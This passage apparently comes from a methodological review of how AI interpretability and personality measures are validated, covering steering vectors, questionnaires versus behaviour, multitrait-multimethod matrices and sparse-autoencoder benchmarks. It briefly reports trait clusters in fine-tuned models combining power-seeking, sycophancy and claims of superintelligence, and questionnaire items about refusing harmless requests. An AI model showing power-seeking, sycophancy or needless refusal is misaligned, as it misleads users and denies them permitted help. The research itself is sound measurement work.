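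A feature might also respond to a trait other than the one it is named for. A calm reaction to a traffic jam is low in neuroticism, but it might also activate a feature for agreeableness. Running all five features on all five sets of pairs would test this. When the researchers steered the model and gave it a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, they scored each feature only on its own trait. Extraverted choices rose from 45 to 66 per cent with positive steering and fell to 40 per cent with negative steering. For openness, the corresponding figures were 52, 54 and 52 per cent, so that feature had little effect. These results correspond to only the diagonal of Yap's table.

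### Questionnaires, human raters and AI judges

The easiest second method for measuring a trait is a questionnaire, because a language model can answer one in seconds. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests whether a model's answers match its behaviour. Earlier studies had found a mismatch, but they used human personality tests, which might suit language models badly. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests.

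Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors, with reliabilities of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models judged every reply, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and AI judges | People and AI judges |
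|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Questionnaires are therefore a poor second way to measure most of these traits. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations between 0.55 and 0.78, so unreliable ratings do not explain the result. Verbosity may be an exception, but with 25 models the estimate is too uncertain to exclude a correlation of zero.

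AI judges rated verbosity better than people did. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. But AI judges have faults too. Someone who used them to validate the questionnaire's responsiveness scale would have found good support for it, even though human ratings of the same models hardly agreed with it.

Of these methods, human ratings of behaviour are the best check on a persona vector, because the vector usually already depends on an AI judge. Simple counts are a useful supplement when the trait involves something obvious to count. Neither method is perfect, and the human raters often disagreed about individual replies.

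The method used to build a vector can determine whether it affects a model's questionnaire answers or its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built vectors for risk-taking in several ways and steered four models with them. Vectors based on descriptions of personality, including one made with the persona-vector recipe, had more effect than random vectors in 31 of 40 tests of questionnaire answers, but in none of 40 tests of behaviour in two gambling games. Vectors built from the models' own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on questionnaire answers.

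It is also unclear whether the vectors based on choices measure risk-taking, because they kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other game. A general tendency to take risks should carry over between games, so this result would fit better with vectors that represent "turn over more cards".

### Correlated traits or one trait with several names

A defender of trait labels can reply that human traits are correlated too. *ActTraitBench* (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to 94 people and found a correlation of −0.44 between extraversion and neuroticism. Psychologists treat these as separate traits, which is reasonable because they share only 19 per cent of their variation. Overlap between a model's autonomy and its eagerness to use tools could likewise be a real correlation between separate traits.

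However, the comparison with people gives limited support for any particular pair of traits. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), statistical models of human personality fit language models' questionnaire answers poorly. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Hunter, Terry and colleagues fine-tuned three models to strengthen one of 24 traits at a time and measured how the others changed. Predictions based on human trait correlations had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with these changes.

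Yap's table allows a more direct test of whether the labels all name one trait. If every vector moves a single trait, and every measure reflects only that trait, then vector *i* should change measure *j* by roughly *aᵢbⱼ*, where *aᵢ* is the vector's strength and *bⱼ* is the measure's sensitivity. Each column of the table should then be a multiple of any other. The tool-use and autonomy vectors raised tool use about as much as they raised autonomy. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 but tool use by only 0.25, and it reduced the number of turns, whereas the autonomy vector increased it. A single trait does not fit this pattern well, although the standardised effects are only roughly comparable. The persistence and risk columns are nearly identical, so those two labels are the most likely to name the same trait.

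If traits are correlated but separate, an intervention aimed at one should also change that trait more than the others. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, which used prompts and reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended one. The traits separated much better than in Yap's results, though Hunter and colleagues had removed test questions that also measured unintended traits. Even so, many traits changed in groups. One group, found in all three models, combined power-seeking with narcissism, sycophancy and claims of superintelligence.

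Researchers who have correlations instead of interventions need to allow for unreliable measures. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without random measurement error. If "persistence" and "autonomy" correlate at 0.60 and both measures have a reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.67, so the two could still be separate traits. If both reliabilities are 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.94, and there is little reason to keep two labels.

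*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) shows that a full multitrait-multimethod matrix is practical for language models, at least for measures of their output. It scored 75 simulated personas on six traits using three methods. Different measures of the same trait correlated at 0.73 on average, and 68 per cent of the tests met Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria. On two further datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are close in meaning, performed worst.

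No one has reported such a matrix for Yap's vectors, but the tasks could be designed to separate the traits. When a command fails and the user is available to help, a persistent agent tries again, whether or not it also asks for advice, while an autonomous agent without persistence gives up without asking for help. The persistence vector should therefore increase retries in tasks where commands fail and have little effect where commands succeed. The autonomy vector should reduce questions in both kinds of task.

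## Scores that grade concept explanations

Researchers often use automatic scores to choose among extracted concepts. *Readability* scores estimate how easily people can understand a concept, and other scores estimate how faithful it is to the network's computation. Like a "dog" probe, each score is a measurement with a label, so it needs the same kinds of evidence.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a multitrait-multimethod matrix for scores that grade concept explanations in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. They randomly chose 100 neurons and 100 autoencoder features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and scored each of these concepts in 14 ways.

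### Perturbations and word lists

Seven of the scores measure faithfulness by changing a concept's value inside the network and recording how much the output changes. One kind of change is *ablation*, which removes the concept. If the readout is *v · h*, the smallest change to the activity *h* that brings the readout to zero gives

*h′ = h − [(v · h) / (v · v)] v*

For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), the new activity is (0, 4). The other kind is a tiny step along *v*, whose effect Li and colleagues calculated from gradients, as TCAV does. For both kinds, they measured changes in the model's prediction error, its score for the word it had predicted, and its score for the correct word. For ablation, they also measured how much the whole set of word probabilities changed.

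Six scores estimate readability from lists of words. The input list contains the words on which the concept is most active and the context words that most affect its activity there. The output list contains the words that become most likely when the concept is strongly active. A list such as "north, west, east, southern" is coherent, so a person could probably name the concept.

Two of the six scores measure coherence by counting how often the input words appear together in ordinary text. The other four compare the words' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model, using distance or cosine similarity on each side. The fourteenth score follows the usual labelling procedure, in which a language model describes the concept and then predicts its activity from the description.

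### Repeat tests, subset tests and human ratings

Li and colleagues required a reliability of at least 0.9 on two tests. In the repeat test, they computed each score twice and correlated the results. Only the language-model score failed this test, but the others involve no randomness, so they were almost certain to pass.

The subset test compares a score's values on different batches of text, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For *J* batches with equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, it is

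*α = Jr / [1 + (J − 1)r]*

With ten batches, an average correlation of about 0.47 is enough to reach 0.9. A score can therefore pass if its total over all the text is consistent, even if its values on single batches are not. The three scores that failed this test were the two word co-occurrence scores and the one that measured how a tiny step affected prediction error.

Three people also rated every concept's readability from 1 to 5. On the input side, the cosine score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their ratings, and the rejected language-model score had 0.67. The distance score, which had passed both reliability tests, had only 0.26. The 0.9 threshold thus removed a fairly valid score and kept a poor one. The correlation for the cosine score may also overstate its validity, because the raters, like the score, judged lists of words. It shows that the score can measure how coherent a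 list is, but not whether people would understand the concept from whole passages.

### What the matrix shows

Li and colleagues filled the matrix with the ten remaining scores. They used Kendall's *τ*, a correlation based on whether two scores put each pair of concepts in the same order. If there are no ties, a *τ* of 0.5 means the two scores put 75 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

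| Scores compared | Kendall's *τ* | Pairs in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two faithfulness scores | About 0.5 on average | 75 |
| Faithfulness and readability | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65 |
| Input and output readability | Below 0.15 | Below 58 |

The faithfulness scores agreed with one another more than with readability, as they should. But agreement was higher between scores that used the same kind of perturbation, which suggests that some of it came from the shared method (method variance). Suppose one concept usually has a readout of 10 and another a readout of 0.5, with vectors of equal length. Ablation moves the network's activity 20 times as far for the first concept, so every ablation score may rate it as more important, even if the network is equally sensitive to both. A gradient instead measures the effect of the same tiny step for each concept.

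Alternatively, removing a concept and changing it slightly may reveal different things about the network, so "faithfulness" may cover two constructs. The correlations can't show whether this is the case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how to validate faithfulness scores as an open problem, partly because the scores rest on different assumptions.

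The matrix also lacks a method that measures both faithfulness and readability, because every faithfulness score perturbs the network and every readability score compares words. The low correlations between faithfulness and readability could therefore come from the difference in method. The evidence that input and output readability are distinct is stronger, because their correlations stayed below 0.15 even though the same two embedding methods measure both.

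This matrix validates the scores used for grading, not the labels of individual concepts. None of the ten scores uses a concept's name, so swapping names would not change them, as with Pravetz's clusters in Go. Li and colleagues had rejected the language-model score, the only one that used a description.

They also scored a concept vector trained to separate harmful questions from random texts, and it scored higher than the average neuron or autoencoder feature. Its word lists included "violence" and "illegal", so it probably represents something about harm. But it might also respond to questions in general. A high score would not rule that out, so it would be better to test the vector on harmless questions.

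### When constructs and methods are not fully crossed

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept they were meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and ranked 53 models on each. It dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared correlations within and between groups. It could not pair every concept with every method, because the benchmarks' developers had chosen their concepts and methods independently.

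If two bias benchmarks rank models differently, it is hard to tell why. One may be invalid, or their developers may have meant different things by bias. The effect of the measurement method is also hard to isolate. The study could compare score formats only for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which it chose because each had benchmarks in more than one format.

The result depended on how the researchers classified the formats. With three formats (multiple choice, free text marked by exact match, and free text graded by a language model), a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). With only two formats (language-model grading and everything else), the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. In a fully crossed design, concept and format would be nearly independent, so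 reclassifying the formats should change the estimate for concept much less.

An incomplete design can still expose some faults. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

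### Repeating the tests on newer models

Li and colleagues got similar results on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. No published study appears to have repeated the whole matrix on a much larger model, though several have repeated parts of it.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested the reliability of four scores for machine-written feature descriptions. In *simulation*, a language model predicts the feature's activity on each word. In *detection*, it picks out the passages that activate the feature, and in *fuzzing*, it judges whether marked words match the description. *Purity*, which comes from *FADE* (2025), checks whether strong activity is limited to the described concept.

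They varied one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows reliability for Apertus-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, measured as the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
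| Collection of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Model writing the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a description barely changed most of the scores, but drawing a new random set of examples almost completely changed how the features ranked. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Some dependence on the collection of text is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score badly on Wikipedia, but that doesn't justify differences between random draws from the same collection.

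The language model used as the judge may be a smaller problem. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's judgements of feature activity correlated at 0.74 with people's, and that its scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with GPT-5's. But even when two judges agree, both can change their verdict when given a different set of examples.

The difference between input and output also appears in Gemma-2-2B, a newer model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an AI agent to describe what activates the model's features and what the features promote when amplified. Of 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both, 70.7 per cent had different input and output meanings, though most of these pairs were related. One feature responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu, which is reasonable in a network that predicts the next word. The researchers found no connection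 for 7 per cent of the features.

Faithfulness scores still disagree in larger systems, at least for other kinds of explanation. *DocXEval* (2026) compared such scores on models that read documents with text and images. One score correlated at about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, while two had no correlation with the rest.

### An audit of autoencoder benchmarks

Researchers also use scores to decide which autoencoder to trust. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Two resemble tests of discriminant validity. *Spurious correlation removal* trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, and checks whether removing the autoencoder's gender features reduces the bias. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features most important for one class and checks that performance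 drops more for that class's probe than for probes of related classes.

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The last column shows the smallest difference between two autoencoders' single-run scores that is unlikely to be noise.

| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on 113 datasets, using 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
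| Machine-written descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The score for machine-written descriptions here is an average over many features, so errors on individual features partly cancel. It looks much more reliable than in van der Ben and colleagues' study, but the averages in that study were fairly stable too. Someone explaining one decision usually relies on a few features, and the average is little help in judging those.

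Chanin then trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activity built from 16,384 known features and compared the scores with how closely each autoencoder had recovered those features. When the tasks involved features that the autoencoders should have learned, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and recovery was 0.48 to 0.87. For targeted probe perturbation, the correlation was −0.03 at the standard setting of 10 features. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 at 10 features but −0.64 at 500. Even at 10 features, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

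The two scores also fell during training when Chanin removed 500 features, as if training were making the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends abandoning both scores. The artificial features have no meaning in words, so this experiment could not test the score for machine-written descriptions.

In another experiment, Chanin trained four similar variants of one design, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the network's activity. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for very different autoencoders but 0.08 for similar ones. This drop resembles the effect of restricted range in the pole-balancing example.

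Agreement between benchmarks can also be partly built in. *CE-Bench* (2025) adjusted one part of its score to maximise agreement with results from existing methods, so that agreement is not independent convergent evidence.

### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

A reliable interpretability score may still be a poor guide to what a feature can do. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 autoencoders across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Its interpretability score was a language model's accuracy at predicting when features would be active. Another judge assessed steering by rating whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent.

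Across the 90 autoencoders, the two scores had a Kendall's *τ* of 0.298, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.543, when about 50 features were active at once. At about 520 active features it was −0.219, although with 15 autoencoders per level that could easily be chance. The weak overall correlation means that neither score can substitute for the other, but it is not a fault in either if interpretability and usefulness for steering are different constructs.

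Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, which raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328 out of 2. They report that the link between interpretability and steering disappeared after this selection (*τ* = −0.069). But this *τ* is the correlation of interpretability with the percentage improvement in steering, not with the improved score. A large percentage improvement is easier for an autoencoder that starts with a low score, so the result does not show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering features.

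*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) compares individual features instead of whole autoencoders. One example feature activated strongly on words like "primary" and had a high input score of 0.82, but steering with it at high strength only made the model repeat "school". Features with high output scores steered better, even when their input scores were low.
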